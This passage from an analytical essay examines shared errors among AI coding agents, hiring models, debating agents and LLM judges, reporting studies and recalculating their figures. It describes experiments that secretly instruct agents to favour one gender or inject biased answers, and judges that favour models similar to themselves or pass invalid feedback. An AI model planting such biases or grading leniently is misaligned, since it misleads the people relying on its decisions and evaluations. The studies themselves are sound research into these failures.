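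Programmers' different backgrounds did little to prevent shared faults. Every common fault that Knight and Leveson had analysed by then involved programs from both universities, and the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others. Some students, for instance, tested whether three points lay on a straight line by checking for an angle of 180 degrees and forgot that an angle of zero also qualifies. One program failed 231 times from this mistake and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. Two programs can therefore share a mistake and still have quite different failure counts.

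The expected figure of 126 is based on the assumption that all tests are equally hard, so part of the excess may arise because some tests are harder than others. Knight and Leveson considered this possibility. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the independence calculation suggests, not that it never works, and they limited this conclusion to the one application they had studied.

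### The experiment repeated with AI coding agents

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave AI coding agents the same missile specification. The agents used 23 models, run through five coding tools, and each model wrote a program in each of three languages. Of these 69 programs, 48 passed all 200 tests. In a separate run of a million tests, two or more programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with an expected 115.

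That ratio of 3.7 is lower than Knight and Leveson's ten, but it does not show that AI agents are more independent than students, because one program failed 10,469 times and so accounts for most of the 115 joint failures expected by chance. When Ron and colleagues analysed each language separately, the ratios ranged from 17 to 155. Changing the language or the coding tool often did not change the errors. Among pairs of programs in different languages that both failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs. The usual cause was a geometrical mistake. To find the smallest circle that encloses three points, many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three, which is sometimes larger.

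Ron and colleagues also found that voting reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote of three. Their published counts fit almost exactly if 18 of the 48 programs fail on the same 419 inputs. Of the 17,296 possible trios, 5,406 contain at least two of those 18 programs, and if each such trio fails 419 times, the average over all trios is 131. This suggests that voting removed nearly all the errors peculiar to one program but left the shared errors in any trio where at least two programs made them. The errors removed include most of the worst program's 10,469 failures, which account for more than half of the single-program average.

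Fewer than half of the programs (18 of 48) shared the mistake, so larger panels drawn from this pool would be more likely to outvote it. If 25 had shared it, larger panels would have been less likely to outvote it.

A broader study used 224 programming problems. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write solutions in five languages, and measured what voting achieved as a share of what it could have achieved:

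redundancy effectiveness = (group's actual success rate − members' average) / (success rate if independent − members' average)

Majority votes among five programs raised the success rate from 0.88 to 0.91. The effectiveness was 0.44 for groups of five and 0.43 for groups of three, and it fell below 0.3 when all the programs came from the same model. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of language or prompt. This measure suits a department that votes, since it compares the group's actual results with a benchmark instead of inferring them from correlations. But the benchmark treats all tests of a problem as equally hard, so some of the missing gain may have been impossible for any set of competent programs to achieve.

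### People who face several decision-makers

When agents decide separately about the same people, a joint failure occurs when all of them reject the same person. In hiring, the *systemic exclusion rate* is the share of applicants whom no firm interviews. Bommasani and colleagues measure what they call *homogenization* by dividing the actual rate of systemic failure by the rate expected if decisions were independent. The highest possible value of this ratio depends on the agents' failure rates. If three employers each reject half of the applicants, the ratio cannot exceed 4, which it reaches when all three reject the same half.

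Bommasani and colleagues also apply the measure to groups by replacing each person's outcomes with the failure rates of that person's group. In their experiments with US census data, racial groups showed little homogenization even where individuals showed more. A firm that checks only whether its rejections are spread evenly across groups could miss people whom every system rejects.

They then tested whether shared components cause such failures. Models trained on the same people's records generally failed the same individuals more often than models trained on different records from the same population, although the two groups had nearly identical error rates. Sharing a pretrained model had less consistent effects. In tests on photographs, models built on a shared pretrained model produced less homogeneous outcomes than models trained from scratch. Two employers' use of the same base model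 is therefore a reason to measure how often they reject the same applicants, but it doesn't replace measuring this.

In the hiring simulation by Kim and colleagues, the systemic exclusion rate (the share of applicants rejected by every firm) was about 20% when 20 firms used randomly chosen language models, against 0.3% for random decisions. Each firm interviewed a quarter of the applicants, so the rate would have been 75% if all the firms had used the same model for the same job description. The 20 firms gave applicants about as much protection from total rejection as 5.6 independent firms would, since 0.75 to the power of 5.6 is about 0.2. Exclusion was slightly higher when the firms used models from one company, or the latest model from each company, but these differences were small compared with the effect of a single shared model.

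Peng and Garg argue that applicants may nevertheless gain from such agreement. Suppose two firms have one job each. If they rank everyone identically, the top applicant gets both offers and takes the preferred job, leaving the other for the next applicant. If they rank people differently, two applicants may get one offer each, which fills both jobs but gives neither applicant a choice.

Kim and colleagues tested this with 60 applicants and 30 firms that each hired one person. Applicants who found jobs liked their firms more when all firms used the same model, and least when the firms' rankings were random. Agreement among firms also reduced the advantage of sending many applications. Applying to 30 firms instead of one made someone about seven times as likely to find a job with random rankings, but only about twice as likely with a single shared model. Firms did worse with a single randomly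 chosen model, which made the best-rated applicants less likely to be hired. They did best with the latest models, whose greater accuracy outweighed their greater similarity.

These results limit what one can conclude from the 20% figure. If each firm interviews a fixed quarter of applicants, agreement between firms leaves more people without interviews, but it need not reduce the number hired, because firms with vacancies would move down their lists. The gain in the matching experiment, however, is an average over only those who found jobs. With 60 applicants for 30 jobs, that average leaves out half the applicants, and if firms keep using the same models, the same people are likely to miss out again in the next round. Bommasani and colleagues accept that some people must be rejected everywhere when there are too few jobs, and argue that the harm depends on the circumstances. An auditor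 should therefore find out how satisfied the successful applicants are, how many suitable applicants are rejected by every firm, and whether the same people are rejected year after year.

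## Measuring agents that influence one another

All the measures so far describe agents that answer alone. If the works department lets its agents read each other's estimates and revise their own, the biases it measured beforehand may no longer describe them. The next table shows how different kinds of influence would change Team 3, one of the earlier teams of cost estimators. Biases are in percent of true cost.

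| What happens | Biases | Shared bias | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discussion | −30, −10, +10, +30 | 0 | 22.4 |
| Each agent moves halfway to the team's average | −15, −5, +5, +15 | 0 | 11.2 |
| Everyone copies the first agent | −30, −30, −30, −30 | −30 | 0 |

When the agents move towards their average, each becomes more accurate and the average stays right. When they all copy the first agent, they agree perfectly and are all 30% too low. The department cannot tell which will happen from the agents' private profiles, which are the same in both cases. Neither kind of influence would help Team 2, whose agents are all about 20% too low.

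### Before, after and without peers

The department should record every agent's private answer before any discussion, and all the answers again after each round. For each set of answers, it should calculate the shared bias, the spread of biases and the accuracy separately, because the answers can get better or worse as the spread shrinks.

Measuring influence between agents also requires a control, because agents may change their answers simply from being asked again. In the control, the same agents revise their answers equally often but don't see the other agents' answers.

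| | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discussion | 12 | 5 | 77 |
| Revision alone | 9 | 3 | 76 |

The agent gets seven more projects right after discussion, but six of those would have come from revision alone. Counting changes in each direction separately also shows that five right answers became wrong, which the net gain does not show.

To measure the effects of discussion, the department should repeat whole discussions on many projects and treat each discussion as a single observation. Agents in the same discussion do not provide independent evidence, because one persuasive mistake can mislead ten of them at once.

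### The Ringelmann scaling law

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), who also conducted the study of Fermi questions, used a similar design in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*. The title refers to Maximilien Ringelmann, who found in rope-pulling experiments that larger groups produced less force per person.

The main experiment used teams of 1 to 30 copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Each copy answered privately and then revised its answer twice. In the *debate* condition, it saw the other agents' answers and brief reasons. In the *self-correction* condition, it saw only its own previous answer, presented as if it came from a peer. In the *noise* condition, it saw answers to unrelated questions. The questions came from MMLU-Hard and GPQA Diamond, which are multiple-choice tests, and GSM-Hard, a set of difficult arithmetic problems with free-form numerical answers.

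The study measured diversity as an effective number of answers, 2^H, where H is the entropy of a team's answers in bits. This number is 1 if all 30 agents give the same answer, 2 if they split evenly between two answers, and 30 if all their answers differ.

To describe how this number grows with team size, they started from the Kish formula and let the correlation shrink as the team grows, from a fixed value to c/N^β. This gives

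effective number / N = 1 / [1 + c(N − 1)/N^β]

where N is the number of agents and c and β come from fitting the curve to data. If β is 0, the effective number levels off at 1/c. If β is between 0 and 1, it keeps growing, but ever more slowly. If β is 1 or more, it eventually grows in proportion to the team.

On GSM-Hard, debate gave c = 0.57 and β = 0.014, and the effective number levelled off near 1.8. Self-correction gave c = 0.34 and β = 0.252. With these values, the formula predicts 5.8 effective answers from 30 agents. The observed number was 6.1, and 6.4 in the noise condition.

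They also fitted the curve to teams of two, three and five and used it to predict teams of up to 30. The average error was 5.5% for Qwen, and 5.8% and 11.9% for two other small models. This could save a department the cost of running large teams, but the department should check the calculation for itself, because the paper's worked example doesn't match its reported curve. The example lists ratios of 0.93, 0.85 and 0.65 for the three small teams, whereas the curve gives 0.64, 0.47 and 0.31.

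The law is less general than it looks. With four answer options, the entropy cannot exceed two bits, so the effective number cannot exceed 4. Thirty agents that never communicate and choose at random would therefore also reach a "hard ceiling". The fits are close (most R² values were above 0.99) partly because any number that stops growing falls roughly as 1/N once it is divided by N.

Bertalanič and Fortuna also modelled how discussion produces agreement. They assumed that each peer answer an agent reads removes a fixed fraction α of the remaining disagreement. If each agent reads k peers in each of t rounds,

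agreement = 1 − (1 − starting agreement)(1 − α)^(kt)

Reading two peers for three rounds should then have the same effect as reading one peer for six. In teams of ten on GSM-Hard, these two arrangements produced agreement of 0.56 to 0.61. The rule was less accurate when agents revised only once.

### Fewer answers or more shared errors?

The effective number of answers does not show whether agents are right. It is 1 when 30 agents agree on the correct answer, and 30 when they all fail by giving different wrong answers. Finding out whether discussion makes agents fail together requires measuring the correlation between their errors. Bertalanič and Fortuna report both measures, which lead to different conclusions about the 30-agent teams on GSM-Hard.

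| | Debate | Self-correction | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of answers | 1.8 | 6.1 | 6.4 |
| Error correlation | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Effective number of agents, from error correlation | 1.1 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Teams in which all 30 agree | 47% | 12% | 11% |
| Teams in which all 30 agree on a wrong answer | 26% | 3% | 2% |

The controls' six effective answers came from barely more than one effective agent. Most of their variety consisted of different wrong numbers, which can help the right answer win a vote. But here the self-correcting team was right on 28.2% of problems and the debating team on 26.4%, a difference that could be due to chance.

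Debate also produced more unanimous wrong answers, however, which team accuracy does not measure. Compared with self-correction, it raised the share of problems on which all agents agreed on the right answer from 9% to 21%, but it raised the share with unanimous wrong answers from 3% to 26%. After debate, 55% of unanimous answers were wrong, against about a quarter after self-correction, so a department that treats unanimity as a sign of reliability would be misled more often.

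Individual agents nevertheless changed more answers from wrong to right than from right to wrong. In debating teams of ten, 8.8% of answers on GSM-Hard moved from wrong to right and 0.5% from right to wrong. On MMLU-Hard, the figures were 4.5% and 2.5%. Agents on MMLU-Hard switched to the majority's answer 89% of the time when they were wrong and the majority was right, and 60% of the time when they were right and the majority was wrong.

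Bertalanič and Fortuna conclude that the improvement credited to debate comes from revision. The accuracy figures support this for their small models, since a single agent was right on only 10% of GSM-Hard problems and self-correction helped at least as much as debate. But the self-correction prompt told agents to consider what their teammates had said and then showed them their own answer, which they may have read as confirmation, so it was not a pure control. Agents also had to state each answer before their reasoning, so only the later answers could draw on written working, which may explain part of the jump from 10%.

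In another headline result, 30 agents debating on MMLU-Hard produced 1.1 effective answers, no more variety than one agent. Debate did not cause this, because the copies' agreement was already 0.97 in the private round, before they saw each other's answers, and was 0.94 afterwards. Their error correlation also fell slightly, from 0.96 to 0.92, though it fell further in the controls. Debate mattered mainly on questions where the copies had disagreed at first. After adjustment for each question's success rate in the private round, the remaining error correlation was 0.74 for debate, 0.33 for self-correction and 0.04 for noise.

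They also expect strong models to gain almost nothing from teams, so they tested Gemini 3.1 Pro only alone, where it was right on 97% of MMLU-Hard. But low answer diversity does not imply that a team would gain almost nothing. Thirty agents that are each right 97% of the time, with independent errors, would also give about 1.1 effective answers, but their majority would almost never be wrong. Whether copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro would behave like this depends on how their errors correlate, which cannot be measured by testing one agent.

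### Does interaction amplify biases?

*Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* (Li, Gao and Wang, 2026) tested a popular argument for teams, that agents with different roles will correct each other's prejudices. It used 70 scenarios, such as a visa decision, each with three candidates who differed in age, gender and race. Four agents worked in sequence, and each read the reasoning of those before it and assigned the candidates probabilities that sum to 1.

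The Gini coefficient measured how unequal the three probabilities were. It is 0 for an even split and rises as one candidate gets a larger share. In tests with eight models, it generally increased along the chain in every arrangement. Making the agents a doctor, a lawyer, an engineer and a merchant did not prevent this, and neither did dividing the work among a judge, an analyst, a critical "reflector" and a summariser, although the reflector sometimes reduced the inequality for one step. In a densely connected network, the coefficient reached 2.04 times its starting value with GPT-4o-mini, 1.20 times with DeepSeek-R1 and 1.44 times with a mixture of the two.

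This is evidence that agents became more decided, but not necessarily more biased, because the Gini coefficient doesn't show which candidate an agent prefers. If the first agent gives the oldest candidate 60% and the others 20% each, and the last gives the youngest 70% and the others 20% and 10%, the coefficient rises from 0.27 to 0.40 although the preference has reversed. Li and colleagues found that the final choices of one DeepSeek-V3 chain favoured younger people, women and Black people, but showing that interaction amplified those preferences would require comparing them with the first agent's. The prompts also told agents to consider age, race and gender, and the study had no control in which agents revised their answers alone.

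Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Cost of Intelligence*, instead had agents answer privately first. Their questions invite a stereotype, but the right answer is always that one cannot know. They measured how often a stereotyped answer first appears in a conversation that had none (*emergence*), how often agents switch to one that has already appeared (*propagation*), and the number of stereotyped answers relative to the number in the private round (*amplification*). Emergence and propagation peaked in the first round of discussion. The number of stereotyped answers more than tripled in some conditions, but that ratio is hard to interpret without the starting number, since an increase from 1% to 3% is also a tripling.

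Nguyen and colleagues also compared groups of four agents with single agents. On one set of questions, with agents that spoke for social groups in conflict, a single GPT-4.1-mini avoided stereotypes 86.4% of the time. All four members of a group avoided them in 84.3% of conversations when they cooperated, 77.6% when they debated and 26.7% when they competed. The researchers take such drops as a sign that communication can amplify bias, but a group of four also has more chances to fail. Four independent agents with the single agent's record would all avoid stereotypes only 56% of the time.

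The figures show that competition increased bias. At least one of the four agents gave a stereotyped answer in 73.3% of competitive conversations, so the average agent did so in at least 18.3% (a quarter of 73.3%), compared with 13.6% for the single agent. When the agents cooperated, the average agent's rate could have been from 3.9% to 15.7%, so cooperation may have reduced bias. Assigned identities did not help. Without them, a single agent avoided stereotypes 93.1% of the time, and so did all four members of a cooperating group.

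Evidence from financial decisions is more mixed. In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) built 20 teams of three different models each to predict people's incomes or credit risk. Here bias means a gap between men and women, for example in prediction accuracy. The table shows this accuracy gap for three of the income teams under two forms of discussion.

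| Team | Gaps of the three models alone | Gaps after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Mistral Nemo | 0.109, 0.108, 0.115 | 0.133, 0.136 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 | 0.095, 0.108, 0.109 | 0.092, 0.077 |
| GPT-4.1, Grok 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.109, 0.158, 0.080 | 0.080, 0.099 |

Across all the teams, discussion reduced the accuracy gap by a median of 3% for income and 8% for credit. Most other measures of bias also fell, but a few teams had very large increases. Some of these increases may be less serious than they look, because a small absolute change is a large percentage of a tiny starting gap. The income test also had only 488 people, so if half of them were women, different predictions for six people would be enough to raise a gap from 0.109 to 0.133.

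### Biases planted on purpose

Researchers can trace influence more directly by introducing a bias themselves. In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) secretly instructed agents to favour female or male students in borderline cases when predicting who would fail a course. They ran the system with and without the instruction, then added the fall in the favoured group's predicted failure rate to the rise in the other group's. If the favoured group's rate falls from 30% to 25% and the other group's rises from 30% to 34%, the shift is 5 + 4 = 9 percentage points.

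The largest system had one agent that described patterns in the data, one that made predictions and one that judged disputes, along with an ordinary statistical model. The system kept the model's prediction whenever the predicting agent agreed with it. The table shows the shifts in favour of female students in mathematics, in percentage points.

| Model | Single agent working alone | Three agents, instructed one at a time (sum) | Three agents, all instructed |
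|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 8.8 | 7.0 | 10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17.1 | 18.4 | 9.0 |
| Gemini 3 | 38.7 | 18.8 | 36.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 29.0 | 12.8 | 8.3 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 29.6 | 19.4 | 14.3 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the combined effect of biases in several agents is greater than the sum of their separate effects. In this table, that is true of only two of the five models, and clearly true only of Gemini 3. For four of the five, the full system with every agent instructed shifted less than a single instructed agent did. The statistical model probably accounts for much of this difference, so the smaller shifts are not evidence that discussion alone suppresses bias.

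An agent given an instruction can still choose what it tells the others. *Corrupting Ties* (Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues, 2026) removed this uncertainty by replacing an agent's answer with a biased one and comparing each later decision with the same decision in a run without the replacement. It distinguishes between how many decisions change and how many move towards the planted bias. If 6% of decisions move towards the bias and 6% move away, 12% have changed but net adoption is zero. Some models adopted the planted bias, while others changed their decisions without following it or moved in the opposite direction.

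### Why the results conflict

The studies seem to disagree about which arrangement of agents is safest. Li and colleagues often found the strongest amplification in densely connected networks. Nguyen and colleagues likewise found that groups of five GPT-4o-mini agents stayed free of stereotypes in 86.9% of conversations when arranged in a chain, but only 81.8% when every agent read all the others. Chataigner and colleagues instead found that chains were the most easily disturbed and fully connected networks were among the least.

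These results may all be right, because the experiments test different problems. When biases arise by themselves, each additional connection gives an agent another chance to read a biased answer. A single planted answer is one of many that an agent reads in a dense network, but in a chain it may be the only one the next agent reads. The department should therefore test the arrangement it plans to use against the problem it expects.

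The studies also differ in what they recorded before the agents influenced each other, which limits what they can show about diversity.

| Study | What it compares the group with | What it records before any influence |
|---|---|---|
| Bertalanič and Fortuna | Agents that revise without useful peer answers | Agreement and, on the multiple-choice tests, error correlation |
| Li and colleagues | The first agent | The first agent's preferences only |
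| Nguyen and colleagues | A single agent, and the group's private answers | Stereotyped private answers |
| Madigan and colleagues | Each member working alone | Each member's bias |
| Wu and colleagues | The same system without the biased instruction | Nothing about spread, since the researchers set the bias |
| Chataigner and colleagues | The same network without the planted answer | Nothing about spread, since the planted answer sets the bias |

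Madigan and colleagues come closest to testing whether differing biases cancel through discussion, because each model's bias was known at the start. But models with equal starting gaps may still be wrong about different people. A simple vote could therefore have raised the first team's gap from about 0.11 to 0.13 without any discussion, just as the majority in the ten-item example made more errors than any of its members. Comparing the team's results after discussion with a vote on the three models' private answers would show how much discussion itself contributed.

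## How shared errors distort evaluations that use AI agents

An engineer needs days of auditing to find out why a project's cost rose, so the works department might ask one agent to check another's answers instead. Suppose agent J checks agent H's answers and marks each one right if it matches J's own. In the earlier example, H and J gave the same answer on 75 of the 100 projects. Both were right on 60 of these, and both chose the same wrong cause on the other 15. J therefore gives H a score of 75, although H is right on only 70 projects.

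The score is only five points too high because J errs in both directions. It passes 15 wrong answers, and it rejects 10 right ones on projects that it got wrong itself. For any candidate graded this way,

judge's score − true accuracy = share of identical mistakes − share that only the candidate gets right

An agent that was right on all 100 projects would match J only on the 70 that J got right, so it would score 70. J would rank this perfect agent below H, and would rank itself above both with a score of 100.

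### One judge

Kim and colleagues graded models this way, using the judge's own leaderboard answers as the answer key. Their judges overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated that of models stronger than themselves, just as J would understate the perfect agent's accuracy. The overstatement was often larger for models from the judge's own company. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each pairing of judge and model against known answers.

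In actual use, a judge reads the candidate's answer, which might correct a mistake the judge would have made or lead it into one. Goel and colleagues tested this situation with nine judges and 39 models. They asked every model 8,707 difficult questions twice, once with answer options and once without. From the multiple-choice answers, they calculated each model's accuracy and its CAPA similarity to each judge. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

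All nine judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84. Goel and colleagues call this *affinity bias*. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions of the questions (51%, compared with 41% for Qwen2.5 7B).

More accurate models deserve higher scores and also tend to be more similar to a good judge, which explains some of that correlation. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Similarity thus accounts for 12% to 42% of the variation in scores that accuracy leaves unexplained. The effect was generally larger for small judges.

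The control is imperfect because it uses accuracy on multiple-choice questions, while the judges graded answers written without seeing the options. If models that resemble a judge also do relatively well without options, part of their advantage reflects better answers. All the judges were open-weight models from 2024 or earlier. Still, the result suggests that keeping a judge from grading answers from itself or its company's other models does not make it neutral.

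### A panel of nine judges

The usual remedy is to add judges from other companies. Guneet Kohli tested this in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* with nine models from seven families, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. In the main task, the judges decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. A hundred people had labelled each of the 1,000 items, and their most common answer counted as correct. Kohli drew the items in equal shares from those on which people disagreed little, moderately and a lot.

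The judges' errors had an average pairwise correlation of 0.391, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge, Qwen3-32B, was right on 71.8%. On three other datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points. Picking the best judge requires knowing the right answers, so a department without those answers might not do as well. Claude and Gemini, which come from different companies, had the most correlated errors of any pair, at 0.60.

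Agreement among the nine judges was also less reliable than it appears. They were unanimous on 319 items, and 29 of those answers (9.1%) were wrong, compared with about 0.02% expected from independent judges. On another 22 items, all nine were wrong but split between the two wrong labels.

Kohli predicts that independent judges with the same error rates would reach a majority accuracy of about 94%, 22 points higher than the actual panel's. Kohli accounts for difficulty in this prediction by dividing the items into three groups according to how much people disagreed, then simulating each judge's vote independently with that judge's error rates in each group. Accounting for difficulty explained only 6.8% of the gap, or 13.5% with ten groups, so Kohli attributes most of the gap to the judges' dependence on one another.

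That baseline probably doesn't correct enough for difficulty. Disagreement among people only roughly predicts what language models find hard, and items in the same group can still differ greatly in difficulty. In an earlier section, the beta-binomial model, which attributes all of the correlation to differences in difficulty, came close to this panel's rate of joint failures. It also predicts a majority accuracy of 71%, close to the actual 72.0%. The number of judges that got each item wrong therefore cannot show whether the judges share biases or just find the same items hard.

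Kohli also notes that the panel answered "contradiction" on 51% of the items that all nine judges got wrong, although this is the right label for only 16.5% of items. This is weak evidence of a shared bias, because judges choosing at random between the two wrong labels would answer "contradiction" about 42% of the time. Some of the mistakes may also be defensible, since an average of 35% of people chose the panel's answer on those items. But ambiguous items cannot fully explain the shared errors, because the nine judges still counted as only 2.67 independent judges on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed.

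Kohli estimates that a panel of people would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, about twice as many as the models. The estimate uses ten labels per item, drawn at random from those the hundred people gave, so it describes a randomly assembled group, which may be more diverse than ten colleagues who trained together. Individual mistakes also lower the correlation between people, so part of their higher count may come from carelessness, which averaging removes. A higher count does not mean that any one person judges better than a model.

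Rewording the prompt, reversing the order of the labels or raising the temperature left the effective number between 2.15 and 2.17. Asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered it to 1.94. Each change applied to all nine judges at once, so these tests do not show what happens when judges on the same panel get different prompts. Every judge answered the same items under every prompt, so researchers could test this with the existing answers by correlating one judge's errors under one prompt with another judge's errors under a different prompt.

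### A panel that approves too much

The effective number of judges does not measure any leniency they share. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Consensus*, had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty programs by school students, then had the same 14 judge all of it. Human experts had checked the feedback from six of the models and found about 7.5% of it invalid. Most judges passed more than 96% of the valid comments but caught fewer than 25% of the invalid ones. About 29% of the invalid comments got past every judge. If the judges were independent and each caught 20% of the invalid comments, only about 4% would get past all 14.

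A majority vote caught 19.2% of the invalid comments. Jain and colleagues' *minority veto*, which rejects a comment whenever at least four judges object, caught 30.9%. Its estimates of the share of valid comments were within 2.8 points of the truth for all six models.

Those estimates are accurate mainly because two kinds of mistake cancel. Out of 93 valid comments and 7 invalid ones, the veto rejects about 4 valid comments and passes about 5 invalid ones, so the estimated share of valid comments is 94%. With the same error rates and only 60 valid comments in 100, the estimate would be 85%. A department could use the veto to estimate the average quality of agents much like those six, but the veto would still pass more than two thirds of the invalid comments.

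### Combining votes that are not independent

A majority vote gives every judge the same weight. Other rules give more weight to accurate judges, and the *Dawid–Skene* method estimates both the judges' error rates and the right answers from the votes alone. These methods normally assume that judges err independently given the right answer, so when judges share errors, the methods count the same evidence several times.

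Suppose a panel has five judges, each right 80% of the time, and three of them are copies of one model. Half of the answers they judge are right. The three copies vote to pass an answer, and the other two judges, which are unrelated, vote to reject it. If all five were independent, each vote would change the odds by a factor of four, and three votes against two would leave odds of 4 to 1 that the answer is right. But the copies together provide only as much evidence as one vote, so the odds are 4 to 1 that the answer is wrong.

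Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, include such links between judges in the calculation. An *Ising model*, which comes from the physics of magnets, gives each combination of votes a score:

score = sum over judges of h(j) × v(j) + sum over pairs of W(j,k) × v(j) × v(k)

Here v(j) is 1 if judge *j* votes to pass and 0 if it votes to reject. h(j) sets how readily judge *j* passes answers, and W(j,k) is positive if judges *j* and *k* tend to pass answers together. The probability of a combination of votes is proportional to the exponential of its score. One set of h and W values describes votes on right answers and another describes votes on wrong ones, so comparing the probability of the votes under each set shows whether the answer is more likely right or wrong.

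If the links W are the same for right and wrong answers, the pair terms cancel in that comparison, and the best rule is a weighted vote whose weights account for the correlations. If the links differ, whether the judges agree is itself evidence. Suppose two judges each pass half of all right answers and half of all wrong ones, so neither vote is informative alone. If they always agree on right answers but vote independently on wrong ones, any disagreement proves that the answer is wrong, but a weighted vote cannot use this evidence.

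A *latent-factor model* instead attributes the correlations to a hidden property of each item, such as polished prose that makes every judge more lenient. *CARE* (2026) uses this approach with 11 to 20 fairly small judges and relates the hidden factors it finds to features such as length and style. According to Kohli, an earlier version of the method reduced error in the combined verdicts by up to 25%.

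Balasubramanian and colleagues compared four rules for combining the votes of six judges. The judges checked whether a passage answered a question, whether a comment was toxic and whether a summary was accurate. The table gives the share of correct verdicts.

| Task | Majority vote | Weighted vote, assuming independence | Ising model, same links | Ising model, different links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
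| Relevance | 80% | 82% | 88% | 90% |
| Toxicity | 69% | 72% | 77% | 79% |
| Summaries | 60% | 61% | 64% | 68% |

Fitting the Ising models required no human labels, but it did require a lot of votes. The most flexible version has 43 values to estimate with six judges and would have 91 with nine. The 43 values were estimated from 1,000 to 3,000 items. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggest starting with the independent model, trying a latent-factor model if all the judges' votes seem correlated, and using an Ising model if particular pairs are strongly linked or the links depend on the right answer. They also suggest checking the result on a small labelled sample, which the department should do because it cannot tell a shared mistake from a shared insight using votes alone.

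Kohli got much less from other methods. Majority voting was right on 72.0% of the main items, Dawid–Skene on 70.7%, and votes weighted by accuracy on 72.2%. Weights based on the error correlations reached 72.4%. These weights raised accuracy from 92.7% to 94.1% on a test of preferences between two responses but lowered it from 88.7% to 86.2% on another dataset.

The gains were small partly because Dawid–Skene and accuracy weighting both ignore dependence between the judges. The judges also had similar error rates, between 28% and 36%, so weighting by accuracy changed little. Most pairs were moderately correlated, which left no obvious group of copies to discount. On the 51 items that every judge got wrong, no weighting of the votes could have produced the right answer.

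Kohli concludes that the votes contain too little information for any rule to do much better. This conclusion goes beyond the evidence, because Kohli tested neither an Ising model nor a latent-factor model. In the comparison by Balasubramanian and colleagues, the best Ising model beat the independent weighted vote by 7 or 8 points, though on different tasks and with different judges. Their main comparison also does not report a figure for the best single judge, which was the rule to beat in Kohli's study. Settling the question would require applying all these methods to the same votes.

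### Correcting the score with human labels

A judge's errors do less harm once the department has measured them. Suppose an engineer audits some projects and finds that J passes 86% of H's right answers (its *sensitivity*) and rejects 50% of H's wrong ones (its *specificity*). Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

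corrected accuracy = (judge's score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For H this gives (0.75 + 0.50 − 1) / (0.857 + 0.50 − 1) = 0.70, its true accuracy.

Another approach, *prediction-powered inference*, starts from H's accuracy on the audited projects and adjusts it using J's scores:

estimate = accuracy on audited projects + w × (judge's score on all projects − judge's score on audited projects)

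If J happens to pass an unusually large share of the audited projects, the adjustment lowers the estimate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows that the simple version, with w = 1, is unbiased for any sample size. PPI++, a refinement, sets w to make the estimate as precise as possible.

The next table shows how precise each method is if the engineer audits 100 randomly chosen projects and J judges an unlimited number.

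| Method | Standard error of H's estimated accuracy |
|---|---|
| Audited projects alone, without the judge | 4.6 points |
| Sensitivity and specificity formula | 11.2 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, w = 1 | 5.0 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best w (0.4) | 4.2 points |

With a judge this poor, two of the three corrections are worse than ignoring the judge. The best one makes 100 audits about as informative as 117 audits without J. A better judge would help more, but Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that no correction can more than halve the number of human labels needed if the judge is no more capable than the model it grades.

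Very small samples of human labels are also risky because they make the correction uncertain. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a finding that prediction-powered inference can do worse than human labels alone when there are very few labels, and sets a minimum of 15 for reporting a judge's results.

Even 15 is far too few for a precise estimate. In one example from Lee and colleagues, a judge with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70% needs about 200 labels to give an interval narrower than 10 points. But the example assumes a score of 30%, which this judge would give a model that was never right, and the interval is narrow partly because accuracy cannot fall below zero. At a score of 70%, the formula would need about 540 labels, split equally between right and wrong answers. Labeling about 340 randomly chosen answers would give the same precision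 without a judge.

The formula is attractive because the department could measure J's sensitivity and specificity once and reuse them for every agent. Lee and colleagues show that this works if J's verdict depends only on whether an answer is right. It fails when the judge and candidate share errors. J passes 86% of H's right answers because H and J tend to be right on the same projects, but it would pass only 70% of a perfect agent's. Using the values measured on H, the formula would lower the perfect agent's score from 70% to 56%, further from the true score of 100%.

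*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found the same problem in real data. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The table shows what Fiedler would have concluded from the verdicts of a third model, Mistral Large.

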